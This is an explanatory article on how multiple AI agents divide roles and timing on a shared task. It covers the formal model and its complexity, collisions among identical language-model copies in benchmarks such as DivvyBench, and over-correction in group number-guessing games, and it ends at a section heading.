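# Coordination among several AI agents on one task: how roles and timing are settled, and how they fail

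## What agents have to settle when they share a task

Coordination among AI agents means fitting together the choices of several programs working on one task. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes, chooses an action and carries it out in pursuit of a goal. Researchers have studied systems of several agents since the 1980s, long before language models, and they usually require more of an agent than this loop. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, restate the classic requirements that an agent reacts to its surroundings, takes initiative, and deals with other agents by cooperating or competing. They accept that language models react and take initiative, but doubt that the models meet the social requirement, because developers mostly train them in isolation to answer users.

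A language-model agent is one running instance of a model such as Claude or GPT, connected to tools. The model receives text (the task, the result of its last action, perhaps messages) and produces more text. The surrounding software turns part of that output into an action such as editing a file. Two agents on a team are often instances of the same model with slightly different instructions.

A reinforcement-learning agent, by contrast, is shaped by a training program that lets it act many thousands of times, scores the results with a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The two kinds of agent overlap, since developers also use reinforcement learning on language models. But agents that train together can learn to coordinate on the task itself, while language-model agents usually start the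 task without having trained on it. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), for example, tested models that nobody had trained for the environment and that received only a description of its rules in ordinary language.

Teams also differ in who has authority. Some have a lead agent, or orchestrator, which divides the work, assigns the pieces and collects the results. In a peer team, no agent assigns work to the others. Most language-model frameworks use an orchestrator or a fixed workflow, according to La Malfa and colleagues. Having a lead agent doesn't remove the coordination problem, because the lead still has to find a good way to divide the work, and between its messages the other agents act without seeing what their teammates are doing.

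### Tasks that do not split into separate scores

Suppose agents 1 to n each set one variable, x₁ to xₙ, and together these determine a result R(x₁, ..., xₙ). If R is a sum of separate scores, each depending on only one agent's variable, the agents have nothing to coordinate. For example, suppose one agent translates a manual into French, another translates it into Japanese, and R counts the correct sentences in both. Then R(x₁, x₂) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), and each agent can maximize its own score while ignoring the other.

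Now let one agent write a program that sends temperature readings, and another agent write the program that receives them. Each picks a unit. The system works (R = 1) if the units match and fails (R = 0) if they don't:

| | Receiver expects Celsius | Receiver expects Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|
| Sender uses Celsius | 1 | 0 |
| Sender uses Fahrenheit | 0 | 1 |

No pair of separate scores can reproduce this table. If R were f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), the two matching cells would add up to f₁(C) + f₂(C) + f₁(F) + f₂(F), and so would the two mismatching cells. But the matching cells add up to 2 and the mismatching cells to 0. From here on, a multi-variable task means one whose result depends jointly on what different agents set, as it does here.

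Agents can sometimes choose separately even when the team's reward R is not a sum of separate scores. If R = x₁ · x₂ and each agent sets one variable between 0 and 10, each can safely choose 10 whatever the other does. Choosing separately causes trouble when the best value of one variable depends on the value of another. Such interactions can make the team's reward smaller or larger than the sum of what each agent would earn alone. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) describes two robots that can run experiments at different sites. If both run the same experiment, they may waste their resources, and the team earns less than that sum. If they run it at different times of day, the combined data may be better, and the team earns more.

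### Who does what, and when

The agents then have to settle which of them sets which variable (role allocation) and in what order, or at what moment, they act (timing). A role is the part of the task that one agent takes and the others leave to it. A job title is not enough to define a role. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theory of Scene* that a label like "Leader" identifies an agent without specifying which targets belong to it.

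In the temperature example, the roles look settled from the start, since each agent has its own program and its own unit to pick, but the system can still fail. Settling the timing would prevent this, with the sender choosing first and the receiver reading that choice before making its own. Changing the roles so that one agent sets both units would also prevent it. Another fix is a convention, a rule such as "always use Celsius" that settles an arbitrary choice and works only if every agent follows it. Roles and timing can therefore substitute for each other to some extent.

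Agents act "simultaneously" here when each chooses without seeing the others' current choice, even if they don't act at the same instant. Hasan and BusiReddyGari compare this with a sequential mode, in which agents act in a fixed rotation and each one sees the state the previous agent left. Real systems are often less orderly than either. One agent may deliver new data before another has finished with the last batch, so the system must store the data or tell the sender to wait. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 works on language-model teams that model or discuss this kind of asynchronous interaction, in a literature of more than 1,400 articles.

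Designers can treat coordination as separate from the agents themselves. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, define a coordination layer that specifies which agents exist, who may send messages to whom, who decides what, when the agents synchronise and how their outputs combine. The model and its sources of information belong to other layers. On this view, the same model with the same tools can form quite different teams, and experimenters must keep the other layers constant to measure the effect of coordination.

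### Exclusive, joint and sequential dependence

What counts as a good allocation depends on how the parts of the task hang together. Yuan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of dependence.

Exclusive dependence holds when only one agent may take something, so the agents have to make different choices. Two drivers, for example, cannot use one parking space. In software, if two agents open the same file, edit it separately and save it, the later save overwrites the earlier agent's work.

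In joint dependence, several agents must act on the same thing at once, as when two people lift a piano. A software example is changing the format in which an app and its server exchange data. If the agent in charge of the server switches to the new format and the agent in charge of the app does not, the connection breaks, even if both versions of the code are good.

Sequential dependence means that one agent needs another's output before it can start. For example, an agent that measures a program's speed needs a working build from the agent that compiles it. The dependent agent can fail by starting too early or by never starting. If two agents each wait for the other's output, neither can proceed, which is called a deadlock.

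Exclusive and joint dependence call for opposite habits. An agent that always avoids what it expects its teammates to choose will do well at parking and badly at moving a piano. Agents that reason alike from the same information have particular trouble with exclusive dependence, because nothing makes them choose differently. One task can easily contain several kinds of dependence. In Overcooked, a cooking game that researchers use as a test, two agents share stations that only one can use at a time, and the recipe also fixes the order of some steps.

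### The standard formal model

Researchers usually write such problems down as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the current actions, however the agents got there. "Partially observable" means that an agent may see only part of that state. Goldman and Zilberstein illustrate the model with two robots that move about a grid, cannot see each other, and should meet as soon as possible. For two agents its parts are:

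- S, the set of possible states. Here a state records where both robots are.
- A₁ and A₂, the actions open to each agent, such as moving one cell north.
- P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), the probability that the joint action (a₁, a₂) leads from state s to state s′. A robot that tries to move may fail and stay put.
- R(s, a₁, a₂, s′), the reward, a single number for the whole team. A small cost on every move makes the quickest meeting the best one.
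- Ω₁ and Ω₂, the observations each agent can receive. Each robot observes its own coordinates.
- O(o₁, o₂ | s, a₁, a₂, s′), the probability that the agents receive a given pair of observations.
- T, the horizon, which is the number of steps before the process ends.

An agent's local policy δᵢ maps everything that agent has observed so far to its next action. A joint policy is one local policy per agent, and solving the problem means finding the joint policy with the highest expected total reward. This extends the earlier multi-variable task to decisions made over time. Each agent's variable is now its entire policy, and the expected total reward replaces R(x₁, ..., xₙ).

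The model also fits language-model agents. In Hasan and BusiReddyGari's test, agents sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. The state records who holds which fork, how hungry each agent is and how many meals it has had. An agent can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release or wait. Its observation is text in its prompt that describes its two adjacent forks and its own meals. An episode lasts at most 30 steps. The experimenters compute the reward afterwards, and the agents don't use it to choose actions.

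### How hard the problem is in the worst case

The number of possible policies grows very quickly. An agent with two actions, two possible observations and ten steps to plan can face 1,023 different observation histories when choosing an action. Its policy needs an action for each history, so there are 2¹⁰²³ possible policies, or roughly 10³⁰⁸. A planner for two such agents has to consider pairs of these policies.

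In 2002 Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that in general no algorithm can avoid the difficulty of finding the best joint policy. They studied the yes-or-no question of whether any joint policy reaches a given expected reward. For a single agent that sees the whole state, this problem is in P, the class of problems solvable in time polynomial in the size of the input. For a single agent with only partial information about the state, over horizons shorter than the number of states, it is PSPACE-complete, among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. For two or more agents, it is NEXP-hard, and NEXP-complete with the same limit on the horizon. NEXP is the class of problems for which a machine that guessed the right answer could check it in exponential time.

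No polynomial-time algorithm exists for the general problem, because P and NEXP provably differ. This result does not depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP, as many hardness results do. If EXP and NEXP also differ, as most researchers believe, the worst cases take more than exponential time. With an unlimited horizon, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case.

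Bernstein and colleagues prove this difficulty by turning a puzzle known to be NEXP-complete into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether given types of tile can cover an enormous board, under rules about which types may sit side by side. In the two-agent version, the environment picks two squares at random and reveals one to each agent, and each agent must then choose a tile for its square. If the squares are the same, the tiles must be the same, and if the squares are neighbours, the tiles must be compatible. Each agent learns only one binary digit of the position of the other's square, which is far too little to identify it. The agents can be sure of succeeding every time only if both policies contain the same valid tiling of the whole board, so finding a perfect joint policy amounts to solving the puzzle.

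Splitting the information between two agents is enough to produce this result, even if their combined observations would reveal the entire state. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that an efficient way to turn every team problem into a single-agent problem of similar size could exist only if the complexity classes PSPACE, EXP and NEXP were the same.

A worst-case theorem covers everything the model can express, including tasks built specifically to encode tiling puzzles, so an ordinary task may be far easier. Goldman and Zilberstein identify some easier cases. If no agent's actions affect another's local state or observations, and the observations together reveal the full state, the problem becomes NP-complete. If the team also has a single goal and every action costs the same, it becomes P-complete. In the robot example, one meeting place is named in advance, and each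 robot then only has to work out its own quickest route. Free communication that reveals the full state at every step can also make the problem P-complete, although real messages take time and money.

Accepting a nearly optimal plan is a less reliable way to avoid this difficulty. Goldman and Zilberstein cite a proof that, in the worst case, even approximating the optimum is in the same complexity class as finding it. Some methods could still do well on the tasks people actually have, without a guarantee for all of them.

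The theorem is also about computing a plan, not about how agents behave. It assumes a planner that has the full model and works out every policy beforehand. Language-model agents typically read a prompt and pick the next action, so they can fail at problems that are easy to solve in theory, such as the table with the forks. Picking up forks in a fixed order is a simple rule that prevents deadlock, yet all five language models that Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested deadlocked in at least a quarter of their episodes when acting simultaneously without messages.

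### Agent teams in 2026

Readers are most likely to come across agent teams in software development. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, a lead session can start several teammates, which share a task list and message each other. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes two ways of allocating roles: the lead assigns tasks, or a teammate that has finished one claims the next free one. A lock handles exclusive dependence by stopping two teammates from claiming the same task at once. For sequential dependence, the software prevents teammates from claiming a task until the tasks it depends on are complete.

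The lock protects only the claim on a task, so two teammates with different tasks can still overwrite each other's edits. Anthropic advises giving each teammate its own set of files. Teammates also sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which holds up everything that depends on it. The feature is experimental and off by default, and Anthropic recommends it mostly for work that needs little coordination. For sequential work, edits to the same file or tasks with many dependencies, it recommends a single session or helpers that report back to one main agent.

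Other arrangements avoid some of the problem by isolating the agents. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes a command that splits one large change among 5 to 30 agents, each working in its own copy of the code and submitting its own proposed change. For bigger jobs, such as a migration across 500 files, a script rather than a lead agent can hold the plan.

Researchers also use peer teams on open-ended problems. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared directory and no predefined roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, a team of k agents solved as many tasks as 4k agents working independently. A team of four also wrote a 1,957-byte program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy, smaller than the best known human entry, which is 2,461 bytes. Park and colleagues found that the advantage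 depended on plenty of computing power and a clear measure of progress. When either was missing, independent agents could do better.

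## Why identical agents make the same choice

Copies of one model with nearly the same prompt tend to reason alike from the same information, a condition researchers call symmetry, so they tend to make the same choice. When they need to choose differently, they collide, and if they all respond to the collision in the same way, they collide again.

### Identical processors on a ring

Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that identical deterministic processors in some networks cannot elect a leader. A processor is deterministic if its state and the messages it receives fully determine what it does next. Electing a leader means that exactly one processor becomes leader and every processor knows whether it is the leader.

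Itai and Rodeh retell her argument in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks* with four processors on a ring, where each processor is always in the same state as the one opposite. If one becomes the leader, so does the one opposite, and the ring has two leaders. If none does, the program never finishes.

*Leader Election*, a textbook chapter, shows that if all the processors on a ring also start in the same state and act in lockstep, none ever becomes different from the rest, however good their program is. In each round they all send the same messages, because they are in the same state, and the ring layout means they all receive the same messages too. They do the same computation on these messages and finish the round in the same state, so the next round goes the same way.

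The result depends on the shape of the network. In a star, the processor in the middle has more connections than the others, so it can take the lead. Giving each processor a different number also solves the problem, because the processors can agree that the one with the highest number leads.

Identical agents can also use random choices to settle on a leader. In Itai and Rodeh's method for processors in a ring, each of the *a* processors still in the running uses its own source of random numbers to become a candidate with probability 1/*a*. Candidates send markers round the ring so that every processor can count the candidates. A single candidate becomes the leader. If there are several, only they stay in the running for the next round, and if there are none, the same processors try again. On a large ring this takes about 2.44 rounds on average.

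### Copies of a language model

A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable piece. Two copies with the same prompt and observation compute the same probabilities, even if their draws sometimes differ.

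Yuan and colleagues built a test called DivvyBench to isolate this problem. Two agents have to take eight targets within ten steps. The targets are coloured balls on a table, areas for drones to survey, or places to search in a home. At each step both agents choose a target at the same moment, without exchanging messages. The test has three settings:

- In the Competitive setting, the team takes a target only if exactly one agent chooses it. A perfect team needs four steps.
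- In the Cooperative setting, both agents have to choose the target in the same step. A perfect team needs eight steps.
- The Mixed setting has four targets of each type, and a perfect team needs six steps.

An episode succeeds only if the team takes all eight targets. The main experiments used two instances of the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as agents. Their prompts were the same except for a line that called one the Leader and the other the Follower.

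At temperature 0, the pair didn't finish a single Competitive episode with the coloured balls. Both agents went for the same ball, and after each collision they both switched to the same new one and collided again. Adding these labels made no difference, since a title alone doesn't define a role.

### How often independent choices collide

Suppose two agents choose independently among K targets, both with the same probabilities p₁ to p_K. They choose the same target with probability p₁² + ... + p_K². This sum is smallest, at 1/K, when all the targets are equally likely, so the agents choose different targets with probability at most 1 − 1/K.

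Yuan and colleagues prove the general version. If N agents choose independently from one distribution over K targets, and K is at least N, then

P(all differ) ≤ (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) ··· (1 − (N − 1)/K).

When every agent chooses uniformly, each factor is the chance that the next agent avoids the targets already taken. Any shared preference for some targets makes a collision more likely. Changing the model, prompt or temperature cannot make collisions less likely than the bound allows, as long as the agents draw independently from the same distribution.

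With two agents and eight targets, the chance of avoiding a collision in one step is at most 7/8. To take all eight targets in four steps, the agents must also avoid colliding when six, four and two targets are left. The chance of succeeding in all four steps is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 0.27. With five agents and ten targets, the chance of avoiding a collision in even one step is at most 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.30.

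The figure of 0.27 understates how well random choice works, because DivvyBench allows ten steps rather than four. Two programs that chose uniformly among the remaining targets would need 8/7 + 6/5 + 4/3 + 2 ≈ 5.7 steps on average and would finish about 98% of Competitive episodes in time.

Language models do much worse than that because their choices are far from uniform. When Yuan and colleagues gave both agents identical descriptions and raised the temperature to 1.0, the pair finished only 11.3% of Competitive episodes, even with the reasoning instructions that did best in the study. A higher temperature adds some noise, but both agents still strongly prefer the same targets.

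When the agents have to meet, random choice rarely succeeds. Two agents choosing uniformly among eight targets pick the same one one time in eight, and the two random programs would finish a Cooperative episode about once in 1,800 attempts. Here the team needs a strong shared preference. With the same instructions and identical descriptions, the pair finished every Cooperative episode at temperature 0.

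Yuan and colleagues also cover agents whose probabilities differ. They measure the difference by the total variation distance, which is 0 if two agents have the same probabilities and 1 if they have no possible target in common. The agents can be certain to choose different targets only if the distance is 1, and certain to choose the same target only if it is 0. No single distance therefore works for a task with both kinds of target.

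Other games show the same contrast between meeting and separating. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of thirteen models play single-round games without messages, and told each copy that the others ran the same model. They scored joint outcomes from −1 (worst) to 1 (best), with 0 set at the game's worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Copies mostly did well in two-player games that reward matching, but several open models scored below −0.5 in games that reward choosing differently.

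GPT-5.6 Luna, however, scored at least 0.86 in those games. Copies that draw from the same distribution over two options differ at most half the time, so this model's copies probably used some difference between the players. The experimenters queried them as Player 1 and Player 2, and those labels would be enough.

### Predicting a copy of yourself

A common suggestion is that agents should predict what their teammates will do. Researchers call this theory of mind, after the human ability to work out what other people believe and intend. Each agent writes down what it thinks its teammate believes, predicts the teammate's next choice, and picks the best response to it.

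Suppose the red ball stands out most. Agent A predicts that B will take red, so A takes blue. B reasons the same way and also takes blue, so both predictions are wrong and the agents collide. Thinking one step further only moves the collision to another ball. As long as the agents reason identically, neither can correctly predict the other's choice and avoid it. If A expected B to take blue, A would choose another ball, but so would B, making A's prediction wrong.

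The measurements fit this argument. In the Competitive setting, agents using the basic version of this method predicted their teammate's target correctly 34% of the time at the first step and about 31% after that, so seeing the teammate's earlier choices didn't help. In the Cooperative setting they were right more than 90% of the time, but agents in that setting mostly succeed without any prediction.

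Prediction raises Competitive success from 40.7% to 72.7%, because the draws are random and imperfect predictions sometimes lead the agents to choose different targets. But it lowers Cooperative success from 96.7% to 86.7%. If several balls stand out equally, each agent guesses which one the other will choose. The guesses don't always agree, so the agents choose the same ball less often than they would without prediction.

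Telling agents that they are copies doesn't ensure that they coordinate either. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that frontier models failed to coordinate even in very simple settings. According to Yuan and colleagues, the models that failed included agents that knew their partner was an identical copy.

Prediction is more likely to work when only one agent does it. Yuan and colleagues paired an agent that predicts with one that takes the most useful action it sees. The pair finished 97.3% of Competitive episodes in one arrangement, but only 74.0% when the two agents swapped methods. Giving agents different methods can break the symmetry, but the result depends heavily on which agent gets which method.

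Telling agents to think about the others may also work better when the agents already differ. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) found that such an instruction strengthened the division into roles among agents with their own personas in a number-guessing game.

### Reading the division of work from the scene

Yuan and colleagues' own remedy, Theory of Scene, drops the prediction. It adds instructions to the prompt and requires no extra training. Before acting, each agent writes down whether the roles already divide the work or leave everyone competing for the same targets, and whether each target involves joint, exclusive or sequential dependence.

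The agent then orders the targets in a way that a copy looking at the same scene would also choose, such as list order or alphabetical order. If a target needs both agents, both take the first one in that order. If only one agent may take each target, the public label determines which targets each agent takes. For example, the Leader could take the first half of the list and the Follower the second half. For a chain of steps, each agent works on the stage assigned to its role.

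In this scheme the similarity of the agents is useful, because it leads them to the same plan. The label then gives each agent a different part of that plan. DivvyBench success rates, over 150 episodes in each setting, were:

| Method | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| Theory of mind | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
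| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

All three methods had the Leader and Follower labels. The Competitive score is weaker evidence than the Mixed score, because uniform random choice would reach about 98% on Competitive. On Mixed, the same two agents had to meet on four targets and separate on the other four.

Yuan and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. When they replaced the labels with identical descriptions, Competitive success at temperature 0 fell from 100% to 0.7%. Angluin's result would lead us to expect this, since good reasoning can't separate agents that have nothing to tell them apart. Calling the agents A0 and A1 brought success back to 92.7%. These names carry exactly as much information as "Leader" and "Follower", so the wording also had some effect.

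Removing the question about what each target requires reduced Mixed success from 99.3% to 18.0%. Removing the question about who owns the work made no real difference in DivvyBench. In GovSim, a game in which five agents harvest from one regrowing resource, removing it reduced how long the resource lasted from 85.2% of the rounds to 58.1%. Agents that skipped this question tended to divide up the whole stock instead of the amount that would grow back.

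Yuan and colleagues also added both questions to the theory-of-mind prompt. Competitive success rose to 88.7%, but Cooperative success dropped to 68.7%. The agents now had the information they needed to meet but still acted on their separate predictions.

DivvyBench is a favourable test for this method. The prompt labels each target as needing one agent or both, and the method supplies a rule for each type, so the agents mainly have to read the labels and apply the rules. In real work, much of the difficulty is noticing how the pieces depend on each other. For example, two files can look independent even though both rely on the same data format.

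The 150 episodes in each setting cover only three layouts, one per scenario, each run 50 times. The narrow margins of error therefore reflect random variation in the model's answers, not how well the method would handle new scenes. Yuan and colleagues also switched off the model's thinking mode, which would have let it reason longer before answering.

### The same branch name, eighteen times

Real tasks often have far more than eight options, which should make collisions rare by the bound above. If 30 agents each picked one of a million names uniformly at random, the chance that any two would match is about 0.04%.

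Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes thirty agents, built on the same model, that came online at the same time to create a game together. Eighteen of them started a branch, a separate line of work in a shared code repository, and gave it the same name, "mvp-game-loop". A huge number of possible names doesn't prevent duplicates if most of the agents prefer the same one.

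The agents' larger choices were similar too. When asked to write short fiction with no guidance on the subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another experiment, where each agent in a group had to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which produces images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

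A duplicate branch name is easy to fix, but duplicate projects waste more work because the team runs many attempts and gets only a few different ones. Because the agents are similar, a bad decision by one is also likely to appear in many others. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players do best together by cooperating but can each gain by defecting, the agents all defected at the same time and lowered their own rewards.

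These examples come from Anthropic's own experiments with its Claude models and don't show how common duplication is in general. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude. It still expects many agents in the same situation to act more alike than people would.

### Different models, views and histories

Using different models helps less than one might expect. Yuan and colleagues paired their Qwen agent with Google's Gemma-4-26B. Without prediction, Competitive success rose only from 40.7% to 53.3%, so models from two companies still collided often. Average success with theory of mind rose from 71.1% to 83.8%, because each agent was no longer predicting a copy of itself. With a weaker partner, Qwen3.5-9B, the theory of mind average was 66.2%. Theory of Scene stayed above 98% in both pairings.

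It is unclear how similar different models are in general. The well-known "Artificial Hivemind" claim is that language models give strikingly uniform answers to open-ended questions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that much of the measured similarity, but not all of it, comes from answering the same prompt, and that changes to the prompt reliably made the answers more diverse. They leave open whether the hivemind is real. Agents on a team can collide either way, because a shared preference on the particular choice they face is enough.

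Small differences in what the agents see can matter more than the choice of model. In another DivvyBench test, one agent saw the list of targets in reverse order. Without prediction, Competitive success rose from 40.7% to 94.7% and Cooperative success fell from 96.7% to zero, because the agents had mostly been taking the first target on the list.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar habit in models that tried to settle on one answer without communicating. One model often reasoned at length about the options and then took the first, even though the experimenters had shuffled them. More reasoning didn't improve agreement.

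With the reversed list, Theory of Scene still succeeded in 93.3% of Cooperative and 83.3% of Mixed episodes. Its agents often sorted the targets by name, which gives the same order however the list is arranged. But success was lower than with identical lists, so differences in context can also disrupt a plan that relies on a shared view.

A history of failed attempts can help agents notice that they are stuck. In *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025), each agent in a ring tries to have a different colour from its neighbours. With two colours and an odd number of agents, at least one clash always remains. If neighbours with the same colour all switch at once, they clash again.

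Agents running OpenAI's o3 model kept notes from round to round, and some of them learned to wait before switching. This worked because the others kept switching. If all the agents had waited in the same round, they would have stayed stuck. In a smaller trial, GPT-5.1 came up with a more dependable rule: the agent with the lowest number switches and the others stay.

Parsaee and colleagues ran each main setup only five times. A simple program that updates its colour with a fixed 30% probability had fewer clashes on average than o3, although o3 was less likely to undo its progress.

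Agents can also create a difference deliberately by drawing random numbers and sharing them. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, tested this with reinforcement-learning agents that share one policy. Two agents earn a reward only if they choose different actions. They never succeed if each always takes the policy's most probable action, but succeed half the time if they sample from the policy.

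In Patil and colleagues' method, each agent draws a random number at every step, and all the agents see all the numbers. Each agent ignores teammates with lower numbers than its own, so agents with the same policy behave differently. With this ranking, the pair succeeded every time. When each agent's network had random noise instead of a shared ranking, the pair succeeded half the time.

Random numbers work well because the collision bound falls quickly as they get longer. Drawing a random string of k bits is like choosing uniformly among K = 2ᵏ targets, so with 20 bits, two agents draw the same string only about once in a million times.

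The random numbers may add nothing when the environment already makes the agents different. In a food-gathering game, agents did about as well without the ranking as with it, because food kept reappearing at random places and each agent faced a different situation.

That kind of difference can disappear when the task changes. Patil and colleagues trained teams on a small battle in a simplified version of the video game StarCraft, then moved them to a larger one without further training. Teams with the ranking won 49.7% of the larger battles, and teams without it won none. But the ranking was a handicap in the small battle they had trained on, where teams with it won 83.2% of the time and teams without it always won.

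## When every agent corrects the same error

Agents often see only the combined result of their actions. Suppose ten agents each set the memory limit for one part of a program, and all learn that the program uses too much memory. If each agent cuts its own limit by enough to solve the whole problem, the program ends up with far too little memory.

*Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation* (Roberts and Goldstone, 2011) studies this situation with a game. A server picks a hidden number from 51 to 100, and each player submits a number from 0 to 50 without talking to the others. The group wins when the submissions add up to the hidden number. After each round, all players get the same feedback. In one version they learn only whether the total was too high or too low, and in another they also learn by how much. Riedl's version for language models gives only the direction, and the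 agents don't know how many of them are playing.

Suppose ten agents must each propose a number so that the total is 73. If they all search the same way, they all propose the same number, so the total is always a multiple of ten. Proposing 7 gives 70, which is too low, and proposing 8 gives 80, which is too high. The group can reach 73 if seven agents propose 7 and three propose 8, but identical agents have no way to settle which three. In Riedl's simulations, agents following a fixed binary search generally won only when the group size divided the hidden number.

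### A simplified model

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows why groups can also miss by a wide margin. It assumes that agents know the size of the error and can choose any number, including fractions.

Let e be the group's error, meaning its sum minus the hidden number. Each of n agents moves its own number by g times the error, in the direction that reduces it. The sum therefore changes by −nge, and the new error is

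e_new = e − nge = (1 − ng)e.

The error shrinks towards zero only if ng lies between 0 and 2. Below 1, the group approaches the target from one side. Between 1 and 2, it overshoots every time, but by less and less. At exactly 2, it swings back and forth forever, and above 2 the swings grow.

With ten agents and g = 0.5, each round multiplies the error by 1 − 10 × 0.5 = −4, so an error of 100 becomes −400, then 1,600. In the real game, the limits on each guess would stop this growth, and the group would swing between its extremes. If only two of the ten agents adjust, the multiplier is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, and the error disappears in one round.

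Having some agents adjust while others hold still is therefore a division of roles, even though all the agents have the same goal. The group needs eight of them to hold still, and they do so deliberately.

An agent that doesn't know n can't choose a safe g in advance, because for any positive g, a group of 2/g or more agents using it never settles. A g of 0.01 works for up to 199 agents, but two agents using it would need about 34 rounds to halve the error. Holding at random doesn't avoid the problem, because the right probability of holding also depends on n.

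However, agents can learn from the feedback. If the error changes sign, the group moved too far, so each agent can halve its g. Starting from 100 with ten agents and g = 0.5, the errors are then −400, 600, −150, −56 and −21, and they keep shrinking toward zero. This works even if all the agents are identical, although in the real game they would still get stuck at the end because guesses must be whole numbers.

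People seem to do something similar. Roberts and Goldstone tested 106 students in 18 groups of 2 to 17. In games where the feedback gave only a direction, the students needed 10.51 rounds on average. Simulated players needed 10.29 rounds if they took smaller steps after the feedback changed direction, and 13.63 if they drew a new random step every round.

The larger student groups also divided the work, with some members continuing to adjust while others barely moved. Groups of ten or more finished faster when their members differed more in how strongly they reacted. Many students said afterwards that they had stopped near the target because they assumed somebody else would react. If too many players do this, the group stalls. Holding too early is also a mistake. If ten players all open with 25, their sum is 250, and one player can only bring it down to 225.

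### Language models over-correct more than people

In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) gave the game to groups of language models and compared them with the student groups. In the games that revealed the size of the error, they measured how much a group's sum changed per unit of error. A slope of −1 means the group corrects the error exactly. In the simplified model, this slope is −ng.

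The students averaged −0.767, so they corrected too little. The models averaged −1.386, so they corrected too much, but not so much that the error would stop shrinking. Some groups were much closer to that limit. Llama 3.3 had a slope of −1.883 in groups of four to seven, which should remove only about 12% of the error per round. It won none of its 25 games, while students in groups of that size won 64%.

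Agents can overcorrect even when they can tell how large the group is. The prompt for two players named the other player, yet Llama 3.3 had a slope of −1.794 in groups of two or three. The slope would be −2 if two players each corrected the whole error.

The models sometimes did better than people. When DeepSeek-V3 reasoned step by step and received only the direction of the error, it won all 25 games in groups of four to seven, compared with 48% for the students. When it also received the size of the error, its success rate fell to 80%, while the students improved. This is probably because each agent tends to correct the whole error when it knows the exact size.

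The models also rarely stuck with one number. In games with numerical feedback and groups of ten or more, 19% of students kept the same number for the whole game, but no model did. Mixing models or temperatures didn't reliably help, and neither did telling agents to develop a consistent role that differed from the others'.

Training worked better. Maini and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a Qwen model for holding, and saved versions of it along the way. Its chance of holding rose from nearly 0 to nearly 100%, and groups often did best with versions from somewhere in between. The simplified model would predict this, since a group overshoots if everyone adjusts and makes no progress if nobody does. All the models in the comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

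### Personas and thinking about the others

Riedl tested whether instructions alone could produce a division of roles. The main experiment had 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents, 200 in each of three conditions:

- **Plain:** the prompt told agents to guess the midpoint of the range still open. This is good advice for one agent searching alone, but it pushes ten agents towards the same number.
- **Persona:** each agent also got a short biography, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music.
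- **Persona plus others:** agents also had to consider what the others might guess and adjust to complement them, a form of theory-of-mind prediction.

The success rates of the GPT-4.1 groups did not differ significantly between the conditions. Riedl then ran 100 groups per condition with each of four other models:

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona plus others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
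| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

For the three stronger models, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 13 points between two conditions. Personas therefore probably helped Gemini and Qwen3, but the table gives no good evidence that thinking about the other agents added anything. In the GPT-4.1 groups, which personas the agents had made no detectable difference to success. Perhaps any stable marker that separates the agents would work, as the names A0 and A1 did in DivvyBench.

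Differences among agents aren't enough to stop a group from overcorrecting, though. Llama 3.1 8B agents differed measurably from one another in at least 80% of groups in every condition, yet most groups kept swinging between too high and too low.

Qwen3 agents also mistook feedback about the sum for feedback about their own guesses. After finding that 8 was "too low" and 9 "too high", an agent would reason in circles, looking for a whole number between them. Riedl reduced the looping by telling agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering, which is also an instruction to hold.

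### What information decomposition measures

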